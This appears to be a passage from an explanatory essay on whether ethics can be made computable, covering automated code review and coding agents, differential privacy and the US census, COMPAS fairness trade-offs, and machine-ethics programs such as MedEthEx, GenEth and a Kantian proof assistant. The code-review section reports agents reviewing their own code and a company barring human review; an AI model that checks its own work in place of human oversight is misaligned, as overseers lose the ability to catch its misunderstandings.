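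The second test also records a decision about whether a reply after exactly four hours is late. The tests do not cover whether it is decent to keep a frightened patient waiting four hours.

In code review, colleagues read a proposed change before it joins the shared program. Style checkers took over part of this work by comparing the code with fixed rules, such as those on layout and naming. Static analysis tools took over another part by looking for faults without running the program. For example, a tool might warn that the lateness function will crash if nobody has replied yet, because there is no reply time to use. According to Nallur and colleagues, this freed reviewers to concentrate on the hardest bugs, the intent of the design, and sharing knowledge with one another.

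### What AI has taken over

AI now does some of the programming work that these tools left to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's own use of coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks with little supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to hand over.

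Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Having a clear test of success does not seem to explain this difference. The agents found model-running code hard to write even though engineers can check its output and time it, much as the Fortran team timed theirs.

The share of the work left to people is also changing. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas that the report sampled for one model, GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to generate key insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

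Because agents write code faster than people can read it, review has become a bottleneck. Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). Among those who answered the question, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem. This continues the division of labour that style checkers began. But half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, which was one of the reasons for having people do it.

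Some companies also want to automate the judgement of intent. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM's instructions to its agents, which forbid humans from reviewing code. The Debian project, by contrast, requires human review of every change. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that Anthropic launched a set of reviewing agents in November 2026.

Automated review has not clearly relieved the bottleneck. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up, but this is only a correlation, and the busiest reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, paid for by a company that sells AI code review. In it, 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents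 had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. An agent that has misunderstood what a program is for may repeat the misunderstanding when it reviews the program.

### Which parts of moral work come with a test

Programming became easier to automate wherever people could state what goes in, what should come out and how to tell whether it is right. Some parts of the hospital program's moral work are like this:

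| Part of the work | Input | Output | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honouring a recorded wish not to hear a diagnosis | The patient's record and the draft reply | Send or block | Does the reply reveal the diagnosis? |
| Keeping a result private | The recipient and the patient's list of contacts | Send or block | Is the recipient on the list? |
| Judging whether a reply is kind | The patient's message and the draft reply | A verdict | Experienced nurses disagree |
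| Noticing that someone else is at risk | Anything in the record or the conversation | A reason to reconsider | Nobody has a complete list of such reasons |

Engineers could automate the first two checks today, and doing so would be worthwhile because programs should not leak results. The bias check that Nallur and colleagues propose as a first milestone can be automated only once somebody has chosen a measure of bias. Judging kindness has a clear input and output but no agreed test. The task in the last row is harder still, because the program would have to recognise what is relevant before anyone could write a test for it.

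People have already made the moral decisions in the first two, as with Moor's cash machine. Somebody decided that a patient may refuse to hear a diagnosis, just as a programmer decided to add *x* and *y*.

### How far programming answers the six complaints

A compiler can fill in nearly everything a formula leaves out, including which registers to use, because every correct translation gives the same answer and only speed is left to choose between them. The details missing from "treat patients with respect" affect what happens to the patient. Depending on how they are filled in, she learns tonight that she has cancer or has to wait until morning. The history of compilers therefore doesn't answer the complaint that ethics is underspecified. Hopper's condition still applies, so somebody has to define the task completely, or the machine needs some other way to learn what people want.

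The precedent is stronger evidence against the complaint that ethics cannot be codified. The priesthood of programmers thought that efficient programming depended on invention that no mechanical process could supply, but a finite set of rules then produced programs efficient enough to surprise experts. An activity can therefore feel like an art to the people who practise it and still be partly codifiable. However, the rules covered only translation, and people still decided what a program should do. Language models now help with those decisions too, but they learned to do so without anyone writing down the rules.

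The Fortran team's experience is most encouraging on intractability. The number of cases that one section of the compiler had to analyse grew exponentially with the number of subscripts (the labels that pick out an entry in a table by row, column and so on), so the team limited programmers to three subscripts. Even in 1978, Backus knew of no method proved to be the best for sharing out registers in programs with loops, but the one his colleague Sheldon Best devised in the 1950s produced code that was very hard to improve. A hospital could likewise restrict the choices its program considers, and also settle for good answers, as Samuel did with checkers.

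Programmers settled vague cases by choosing a rule, as in the test for exactly four hours, and they could do much the same when they were unsure how to read a formula. The Fortran team at first wrote rules for formulas that mixed whole numbers with decimals. They later doubted that these rules were useful and banned most such formulas, so programmers had to state explicitly what they meant. A hospital cannot ban the messages that its rules handle badly, but it can pass them to a doctor.

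None of this helps much when people disagree about the concept itself. Programmers argued about whether a machine could write efficient code, but they agreed on what efficiency meant and could settle the argument by timing the programs. Doctors who disagree about when to disclose bad news have nothing comparable to measure.

Hopper's compiler produced useful programs without understanding English, which is another example of Moor's point that a job may not require the faculties a machine lacks. But a patient may want concern from a hospital, which nobody ever wanted from a compiler.

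## Giving a value a mathematical definition: privacy and fairness

Privacy and fairness are closer to ethics than compilers are, because both are moral ideas that people argue about. Computer scientists have nevertheless defined parts of each exactly enough for a machine to apply the definitions. They have also proved, for both, that no system could deliver everything people had asked for.

### An ideal of privacy that no useful database can meet

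A hospital that publishes statistics wants readers to learn about its patients in general without learning about any one of them. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the standard that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. *Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2006) presents a proof, by the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this standard.

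The obstacle is what readers already know from elsewhere. Dwork asks us to imagine that a person's exact height is sensitive and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Somebody has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They learn fairly little from this until they look up the average, which gives them her height whether or not she is in the database.

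The general proof uses the published figures as the key to a code. Suppose an insider at the hospital knows a patient, Anna, has been treated for addiction three times. The hospital is about to publish its number of diabetic patients, and nobody outside can guess the last digit. The insider knows it will be 7, adds 3 and 7, and passes on only the last digit of the sum, which is 0. The 0 is useless by itself, because any secret digit could have produced it. Once the hospital publishes its figure, anyone with the 0 can subtract 7 from 10 to recover the 3. Blurring the figures doesn't prevent this, because the full proof shows how to recover the same key from approximate figures. A hospital can always meet Dalenius's standard by publishing nothing, or only what readers could have predicted.

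### Differential privacy

Dwork replaced the absolute standard with a relative one, which she developed with Frank McSherry. Published statistics may still harm Anna, but her own decision to take part should make the harm hardly any more likely. A procedure *K* gives ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> that differ in at most one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible outputs,

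Pr[*K*(*D*<sub>1</sub>) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*K*(*D*<sub>2</sub>) ∈ *S*]

*K* is the procedure that turns the data into published results, and it must use some randomness, such as coin flips. *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> could be the hospital's records with and without Anna's. *S* is any group of results, for example all those that would lead an insurer to refuse her. The symbol ∈ means "is in", and Pr means probability, which here comes from *K*'s random choices. The number *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number, zero or greater, chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1, *e*<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.11, so Anna's taking part can make a refusal at most 11% more likely. The formula also holds with the two data sets swapped, so the limit applies in both directions. If ε is zero, no individual's data can affect the results, so the statistics are useless.

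Randomised response, a survey method that grew out of a 1965 proposal by the statistician Stanley Warner, can satisfy the inequality. Suppose the hospital asks patients whether they have ever hidden their drinking from a doctor. Each patient flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, the patient answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the patient flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails.

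A patient who has hidden their drinking says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A patient who has not says yes only when the first flip is tails and the second is heads, which has probability 1/4. "Yes" is therefore three times as likely from the first patient, and "no" is three times as likely from the second. The largest ratio is 3, so *e*<sup>ε</sup> = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

The limit on the ratio also limits what anyone can conclude from one answer. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a patient has hidden their drinking, then sees that the patient answered yes. The answer triples the odds from 3:7 to 9:7, so the probability rises to only about 56%.

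The hospital can still estimate how common the behaviour is. If *t* is the true proportion, the expected proportion of yes answers is ¾*t* + ¼(1 − *t*), or ¼ + ½*t*. If 40% of patients say yes, then *t* = 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30, so about 30% have hidden their drinking.

Protecting privacy this way makes the estimate less accurate. With 1,000 patients, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if everyone had told the truth. With 20 patients, it is about 22 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

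If patients trust the hospital with their true answers, it can give them the same guarantee with much less noise. In the method Dwork describes, the hospital counts the true answers and adds a random number to the total before publishing it. The size of the noise depends on how much one person could change the result, which for a count is at most one. For ε = ln 3, the published total is off by less than one patient on average, however many patients there are. With randomised response, the typical error among 1,000 patients is about 31 patients.

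### The 2020 US census

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify individuals. In the 1990, 2000 and 2010 censuses, the bureau protected people partly by swapping the records of similar households in different places. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, reports in *Consistency of Data Products* that the bureau judged its traditional methods inadequate for 2020. Researchers had shown that modern computers could reconstruct individual records from published tables and work out whose they were.

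For 2020 the bureau instead used an algorithm based on differential privacy. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the algorithm adds noise to a large set of counts and then adjusts them to produce usable tables. For example, the adjustment removes negative counts and makes the figures for small areas add up to those for larger ones. The bureau exempted some statistics from noise "as matter of policy", including the state populations, which determine how many seats each state has in Congress.

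The Census Bureau still had to choose ε. Its *Memorandum 2019.25* (2019) describes the possible values as a range from perfect privacy at zero to perfect accuracy at infinity, and leaves the choice to a committee. The value then rose. According to the bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021), an early test version used 4.0 for data on people and 0.5 for housing, and a later one used 10.3 and 1.9. The bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* gives the final values for the data used to draw voting districts as 17.14 and 2.47, for a total of 19.61. It attributes changes to data users' complaints about accuracy in tribal areas, small towns and counts by race.

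With ε set to 19.61, the inequality allows a result to be about 330 million times as likely with one person's data as without it. That is a weak formal guarantee, but it is a worst-case limit and a poor guide to what a snooper would actually learn, because the bureau spread the total ε over many counts and used a variant of the definition. The demographer Steven Ruggles said in 2021, in the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*, that such a high ε would not offer much privacy protection. The bureau's acting director, Ron Jarmin, described its decisions as the best balance between privacy and usable statistics. Alabama sued because it thought the noise would make the data too inaccurate.

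The noise was modest in most places. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, studied the results of applying the bureau's new algorithm to the 2010 census. The published population of a census block, the smallest area the bureau uses, was wrong by 4.9 people on average. This matters to anyone studying a single block, because the median inhabited block has only 23 residents. But the bureau estimates that the census already had an average error of 5.5 people per block from missing people and counting people wrongly. For racial and ethnic groups, Kenny and colleagues found the new method about as accurate as swapping, although swapping had kept the total population of every block exact.

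Alabama's lawsuit failed to stop the new method, and states drew their voting districts from the noisy data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data* (2024), Cianfarani and Cohen tested millions of computer-generated maps for state legislatures. They found that strict legal thresholds, such as a requirement that districts have nearly equal populations, can amplify the effects of noise. Alabama had claimed that differential privacy stops a state from drawing fair lines, but they concluded that this claim "lacks support", at least for state legislatures.

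### The 2026 ban

The US government has since abandoned the method for its main statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that took effect on June 4, bans adding noise to any statistics that the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes. The agencies must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding them or combining groups, and may withhold them only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. It also acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce detail about small places and groups. The bureau plans to release trial data for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

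Supporters of the ban consider the older methods more transparent and easier to understand, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*. Many statisticians expect the ban to result in less data. In Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, who led the 2020 system as the bureau's chief scientist, predicted that most political mapmakers would find coarsened data for voting districts unusable.

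Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that coarsening can also fail to protect anyone. She has a stake in this, having helped to invent one of the banned methods, but her example is easy to check. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government publishes only totals that combine two businesses:

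- The county's breweries have 32 employees.
- The publicly owned beer businesses have 20.
- The beer businesses in South Bend have 28.

Adding the first two totals counts the North Bend brewery's staff twice and each South Bend business's staff once. Subtracting the third total leaves twice the brewery's staff, so the brewery has (32 + 20 − 28) / 2 = 12 employees. Each total looked safe by itself, but together they reveal this number. Differential privacy was designed for this problem, and its guarantee covers everything published under the same ε, including whatever readers can work out by combining the figures.

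The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the same Department of Commerce that banned differential privacy, published the current federal guidance on the method in final form in March 2025. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais et al., 2025) sets out what people should check before they rely on differential privacy software, including common mistakes in implementing the mathematics. NIST describes the technology as relatively mature but short of standards. Customers need a way to assess a software company's claims, such as a promise that nobody could ever identify a person in the data.

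### COMPAS and two ways to be fair

COMPAS is a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on the risk that they will reoffend. Courts use such programs in decisions about bail, parole and sometimes sentencing. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, summarises ProPublica's findings. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated black people low risk about half as often as white people.

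Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because similar proportions of the black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Both sides had correct figures but used different measures of fairness. Northpointe used predictive parity, which requires the proportion of people flagged as high risk who reoffend (the program's precision) to be the same in each group. ProPublica used error rate balance, which requires the program to flag the same proportion of non-reoffenders in each group (the false positive rate) and to miss the same proportion of reoffenders (the miss rate).

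Chouldechova showed that no program can satisfy both measures when it makes mistakes and the groups reoffend at different rates. She used this equation:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

Here *p* is the base rate, the proportion of a group who reoffend. The equation follows from counting the correct and wrong flags. The program correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − miss rate) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones, all of them for people in the share 1 − *p* who do not reoffend.

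Suppose there are two groups of 600 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The program has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Reoffenders the program flags (70%) | 210 | 126 |
| Everyone the program flags | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders the program flags | 140 | 84 |
| All non-reoffenders | 300 | 420 |
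| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

An innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged, although the program never used anyone's group. Group A has more reoffenders, so at the same precision it also gets more false flags, and these are spread over fewer innocent people.

A designer could bring group A's false positive rate down to 20%, but only by changing the precision or the miss rate. If precision stays at 60%, the program can flag only 150 people in group A and misses 70% of its reoffenders. If the miss rate stays at 30%, precision in group A rises to 78%, so a high-risk rating no longer indicates the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward County data reoffended, some imbalance in error rates was unavoidable at any cutoff where COMPAS had equal precision for both groups.

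Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores should match the actual rates of reoffending in each group, so that about 30% of people with a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that non-reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that reoffenders should too. A program can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. It can approximately meet them only if it is close to one of those situations.

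The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risk. Courts faced this conflict before they used computers, but it was hard to see when nobody had to write the definitions down.

Neither proof shows which measure a court should prefer. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and points out that the choice depends partly on what happens to the people flagged. If they get longer sentences, a false flag is a serious injustice. But some federal programs use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, and there a false flag may benefit the person.

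### What a definition leaves out

A formal definition can also precisely capture something slightly different from what people first wanted. Dwork notes in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that people usually associate loss of privacy with losing control over who sees information, where it goes or what others use it for. Differential privacy addresses how to publish statistics safely, a problem that remains even when all of that is under control. A hospital could therefore publish statistics that satisfy differential privacy and still email Anna's scan to her employer.

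The guarantee is also weaker for groups. The allowed ratio for *c* people together is *e*<sup>cε</sup>, so if four relatives with the same inherited illness join a study with ε = ln 3, the ratio rises from 3 for one person to 81 for all four.

Fairness measures also differ from the value they are meant to define. They compare proportions across many decisions, so they cannot establish whether the court treated a particular defendant fairly, or whether the hospital's program should have sent a particular patient her result at eleven at night. They also depend on what the data record. Kleinberg and colleagues describe recidivism as future arrest, which is a proxy for future crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the base rates already include that bias.

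In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argue for exact definitions of privacy and fairness. An algorithm trained only for accuracy can't be expected to protect either, so designers who want them have to define them precisely and build them in. Kearns and Roth want people to choose the values, using mathematics to see the tradeoffs, such as how much accuracy a lender must give up for a given amount of fairness.

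Exact definitions are also easier to criticise. Suppose a lender approves every black man and every white woman who applies, and rejects all white men and black women. If the four groups are the same size, approval rates are equal by race and by sex, although half the applicants have no chance of approval. Kearns and Roth call this problem fairness gerrymandering. Once the problem is known, designers can also require equal approval rates for each combination of race and sex.

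Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) that this approach leaves out too much, because computer scientists habitually treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and look for fairness inside it. In court, a judge decides whether to send someone to prison, and may follow a risk score, ignore it or follow it only for some defendants. A score that passes every mathematical test of fairness can therefore be part of an unfair process. Selbst and colleagues also argue that fairness depends partly on procedure and context, and that people must be able to contest it, so mathematics cannot settle which definition is right.

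Kearns and Roth, like Selbst and colleagues, leave the choice of definition to people. They disagree about how much of the problem remains after that choice. The COMPAS dispute supports Selbst and colleagues on this point, because knowing the exact trade-off did not settle what a court owes a defendant.

The census is better evidence for Kearns and Roth. Swapping also traded accuracy for privacy, but the bureau kept its swapping rate secret. With differential privacy, the bureau published a number for the trade-off, and tribes, demographers and the state of Alabama could all object to it. In an explainer on the 2026 order, the Data Foundation warns that "a policy choice can hide inside technical work", which describes swapping well. It adds that a policy can demand more than a method can deliver. The order may do this if the government expects coarsening to produce figures for a small county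 that are detailed, accurate and confidential all at once.

Exact definitions would help the hospital most with the complaint that ethics is underspecified, because a program can enforce a limit on ε or check its error rates without understanding why either matters. The definitions would help less with the complaint that ethics is contested. If an illness is more common among older patients, the hospital must still decide whether an alert should be equally precise for old and young patients or miss the same proportion of sick patients in each group. Patients who fare worse under its choice may reasonably object.

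## Moral theories written as programs

Differential privacy and the fairness measures each define part of a single value. A moral theory covers far more, because it applies to any choice a person might face. Several researchers have written such theories as programs. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) conceded that computing people's ethical beliefs might seem impossible, since people hold them passionately and find them hard to codify. They thought it essential to try anyway, partly to prevent harm from increasingly autonomous machines.

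The programs by computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, and a later one that applies Kant's ethics, are now outdated as technology. They are still useful examples because it is easy to see which steps the computer carried out and which a person had to do first.

### Adding up pleasure

One of the Andersons' first programs, Jeremy (2005), applied hedonistic act utilitarianism, a consequentialist theory that judges results by pleasure minus displeasure and counts everyone affected equally. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had thought of this as moral arithmetic, and the program did the sum for each possible action:

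total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

The symbol Σ means to add up these products, one for each person affected. Intensity runs from −2 for great displeasure to 2 for great pleasure. Duration might be measured in days, and probability is the chance that the person will feel the pleasure or displeasure.

Suppose the hospital used this sum to decide whether its message program should send the cancer result at eleven at night. With invented figures, and counting only the distress that the patient and her husband feel before morning, the sums might be:

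| | Send the result tonight | Have a doctor call in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | −2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −1 × 0.5 × 1.0 = −0.5 |
| Husband | −1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 | −1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 |
| Total | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The program would recommend waiting, because −0.8 is the better total. But if somebody rated the patient's distress at waiting as −2 instead of −1, the total for waiting would fall to −1.3, and the program would recommend sending the result tonight.

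Jeremy's user had to supply the possible actions, the people affected, and three numbers for each person and action, so the husband was counted only because somebody thought to include him. The Andersons replied that a human utilitarian needs the same information, and that a machine given it would make fewer arithmetic mistakes, would not favour itself or its friends, and could consider more alternatives. All of this is plausible, but few people who call ethics too abstract are concerned about the arithmetic.

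Some later programs themselves estimated the consequences of actions. Zhong and colleagues describe a 2014 robot, built by Alan Winfield and colleagues, that simulated each possible action and rated the resulting danger to a person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In the experiments, the danger was a virtual hole in the floor, and stand-ins represented the people who might fall into it. The designers had already decided that falling into the hole was the harm that mattered.

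### Ross's duties and the patient who refuses treatment

The Andersons considered utilitarianism a good starting point but took two common objections seriously: it can justify sacrificing one person for the greater good of others, and it ignores what people deserve for their past behaviour. They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, making up for wrongs and not harming others. Ross called these duties prima facie, meaning that each one binds us unless a stronger duty overrides it in the situation. His theory does not include a way to decide which duty is stronger, so a program that follows it needs one.

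With MedEthEx (2006), the Andersons tried to learn the missing procedure from examples. The system used three of the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). It dealt with a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended. She can try again to change his mind or accept his decision.

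Each action gets a score on each duty. Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* that −2 is a serious violation of the duty, −1 a less serious one, 0 neither a violation nor a satisfaction, +1 a minimal satisfaction and +2 a maximal one. Suppose a patient with a dangerous infection refuses an antibiotic because he wrongly believes it is addictive. Trying again might score −1 on autonomy and +2 on each of the other two duties, while accepting his refusal scores +1 on autonomy and −2 on each of the others. The program subtracts the second set of scores from the first, which gives −2 for autonomy and +4 for each of the other duties.

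The table shows this case and three more, again with invented scores. Each number is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| Case | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Experts' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. He refuses the antibiotic because of a mistaken belief | −2 | +4 | +4 | Try again |
| 2. He refuses it with full understanding, after long thought | −4 | +4 | +4 | Accept |
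| 3. He refuses a cream for a mild rash because of a mistaken belief | −2 | 0 | +2 | Accept |
| 4. He refuses an operation that would greatly improve his hearing because of a mistaken belief | −2 | 0 | +4 | Try again |

A simplified version of the learning method works like this:

1. The program starts with the most general rule, which is always to try again. This fits case 1.
2. Case 2 contradicts the rule. The program adds the condition that the autonomy difference must be at least −3, which excludes case 2 and keeps case 1.
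3. Case 3 contradicts the new rule. The program adds the condition that the non-maleficence difference must be at least 1.
4. The rule now wrongly excludes case 4, so the program adds an alternative: a beneficence difference of at least 3 will also do.

The resulting rule is to try again if the autonomy difference is at least −3 and either the non-maleficence difference is at least 1 or the beneficence difference is at least 3. In other words, the health worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence. MedEthEx learned a very similar rule from its own cases. The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before. It also fits Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help them.

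The technique is called inductive logic programming. The Andersons preferred it to giving each duty a fixed weight, because they had proved that such weights could not capture the relationships between the duties. The technique also produces a rule that people can read, and anyone who questions a recommendation can trace it to the cases behind it.

The evidence for MedEthEx was thin. Its one dilemma allowed only 18 cases in which one action was better than the other. The Andersons trained the program on four of them, and the rule it learned gave the expected answers in the other 14. They took these answers from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that other bioethicists agreed.

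People supplied the two actions, the duties, the scores and the right answers for the training cases. The autonomy score may be the hardest of these inputs. To give it, a health worker has to judge whether the patient understands his situation and whether pressure, pain or irrational fear has distorted his choice. She needs much of her moral skill for that judgement, and she has to make it before the program runs.

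The Andersons used the same rule in EthEl, an eldercare system that reminds a patient to take medicine and can alert a supervisor if the patient refuses. A doctor enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to occur, along with similar figures for the lost benefit. The program increases the scores as the hours pass and acts once the rule favours acting. Refusing a vital heart drug therefore leads to an alert sooner than refusing a mild painkiller, without anyone writing a separate rule for each drug. Unlike MedEthEx, which only gave advice, EthEl carried out the action it selected.

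### GenEth and its five ethicists

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to any subject an ethicist could describe to the program. GenEth starts without a list of duties and builds one from the cases it receives. If two cases have identical scores but different right answers, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist must either add a morally relevant feature that separates them or use a finer scale. This helps when people disagree because it can reveal whether they see different features in a case, score the same features differently or weigh them differently.

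GenEth learned a rule from six driving cases for when a car should take control from its driver. The rule makes one action preferable to another if it does better at any one of staying in lane, preventing a collision or preventing imminent harm to people, or if it meets either of two more complicated conditions. If the car must either stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian or leave the lane and miss her, each action is preferable to the other, because staying does better at lane-keeping and swerving does better at preventing harm. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything and that more would refine the rule, but somebody still has to think of the missing cases.

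To evaluate GenEth, five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. Their answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 responses (88%), and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question.

That figure probably overstates the system's agreement with ethicists. About 60% of the questions came from the cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed most about refused treatment, the dilemma that the Andersons had first chosen because they thought experts agreed about it. Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the relevant features clearer. If they are right, some of the disagreement was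 about how to describe the cases, which GenEth leaves to people.

The Andersons argued that a machine should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, and that experts would probably agree about most of what machines are likely to do. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that a decision not to act is also a moral decision. For example, if the hospital's program doesn't reply to a patient at eleven at night, the patient has to wait until morning, which is one of the options people disagree about.

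Susan Anderson later made an exception for driverless cars. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, she says that these cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the public might accept them if a majority could decide what the cars should do when a death is unavoidable. A majority decision would settle the dispute without requiring the experts to agree first.

### Kant in a proof assistant

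Immanuel Kant's ethics looks easier to program than Ross's because Kant proposed a test with a definite form. His Formula of Universal Law allows people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) programmed this test in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof and can often find the steps itself). Singh added about 100 lines of code to an existing version of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

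Kant called a person's principle of action a maxim. Singh represents it as three items (*C*, *A*, *G*): in circumstances *C*, do act *A* to achieve goal *G*. An example is "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get some easy money." The test then works as follows:

1. A person wills a maxim if they do *A* whenever *C* holds.
2. The maxim is effective for that person if *G* comes about when they will it and does not come about when they don't.
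3. To universalise the maxim, the program supposes that everyone wills it.
4. If the maxim would then no longer be effective, it is not universalisable, and acting on it is wrong.

For a maxim *M* and a person *s*, Singh writes the failure in step 4 roughly as

(for every person *p*, *p* wills *M*) → *M* is not effective for *s*

where the arrow means "implies". If everyone made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending and the promises would no longer bring in any money.

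This follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's reading of Kant, in which a maxim fails if universal adoption would defeat the maxim's purpose. On another reading, a maxim fails only if universal adoption would make the act impossible. That reading can rule out false promises, but killing is harder to rule out because it remains possible however many people do it.

Suppose the hospital considers the maxim "When a patient asks about a scan that shows cancer, tell her it is clear, so that she can sleep." If every hospital did this, patients would stop believing good news and it would no longer help them sleep, so the maxim fails. Isabelle could reach this conclusion only if somebody had supplied the assumptions that people stop believing a statement once everyone uses it falsely, and that the patient's sleep depends on her belief. Singh's proof that lying is wrong uses the first of these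 assumptions and defines lying as knowingly saying something false for a purpose that requires someone to believe it. Under this definition, joking is permissible because its purpose does not require belief.

Singh also addresses an old objection to Kant, that his ethics seems to forbid lying to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard replied that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the real maxim is lying to a liar. Singh's program finds that this lie is permissible. However, the finished proof does not use the assumptions about belief that Singh took from Korsgaard, so the result is weak evidence that the program reproduced her reasoning.

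Writing the theory out exactly revealed that the Formula of Universal Law was inconsistent if it applied to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast." Singh excluded these maxims and found no philosophers who had discussed the problem.

To check how faithful the program was to Kant, Singh wrote eight tests. They included whether obligations can ever contradict each other, and whether the system can prohibit both acts that depend on a convention, such as false promising, and acts that do not, such as killing. Plain deontic logic passed none of the tests. Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation, which Singh also programmed in Isabelle, passed two, and Singh's passed all eight. Singh used the tests while building the system, so its perfect score is unsurprising, but they also showed that Kroy's version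 could not prohibit false promising or killing. The tests measure agreement with one reading of Kant, so people who reject Kant have no reason to accept the program's verdicts.

The user of Singh's system has to supply the maxim, the definitions and the facts about how people would react. Choosing the maxim is the hardest part. A man named John Doe who wants to lie for money could include his name among the circumstances in his maxim, which would then pass the test because few people share the name. The program can't reject the name as morally irrelevant because it has no definition of relevance.

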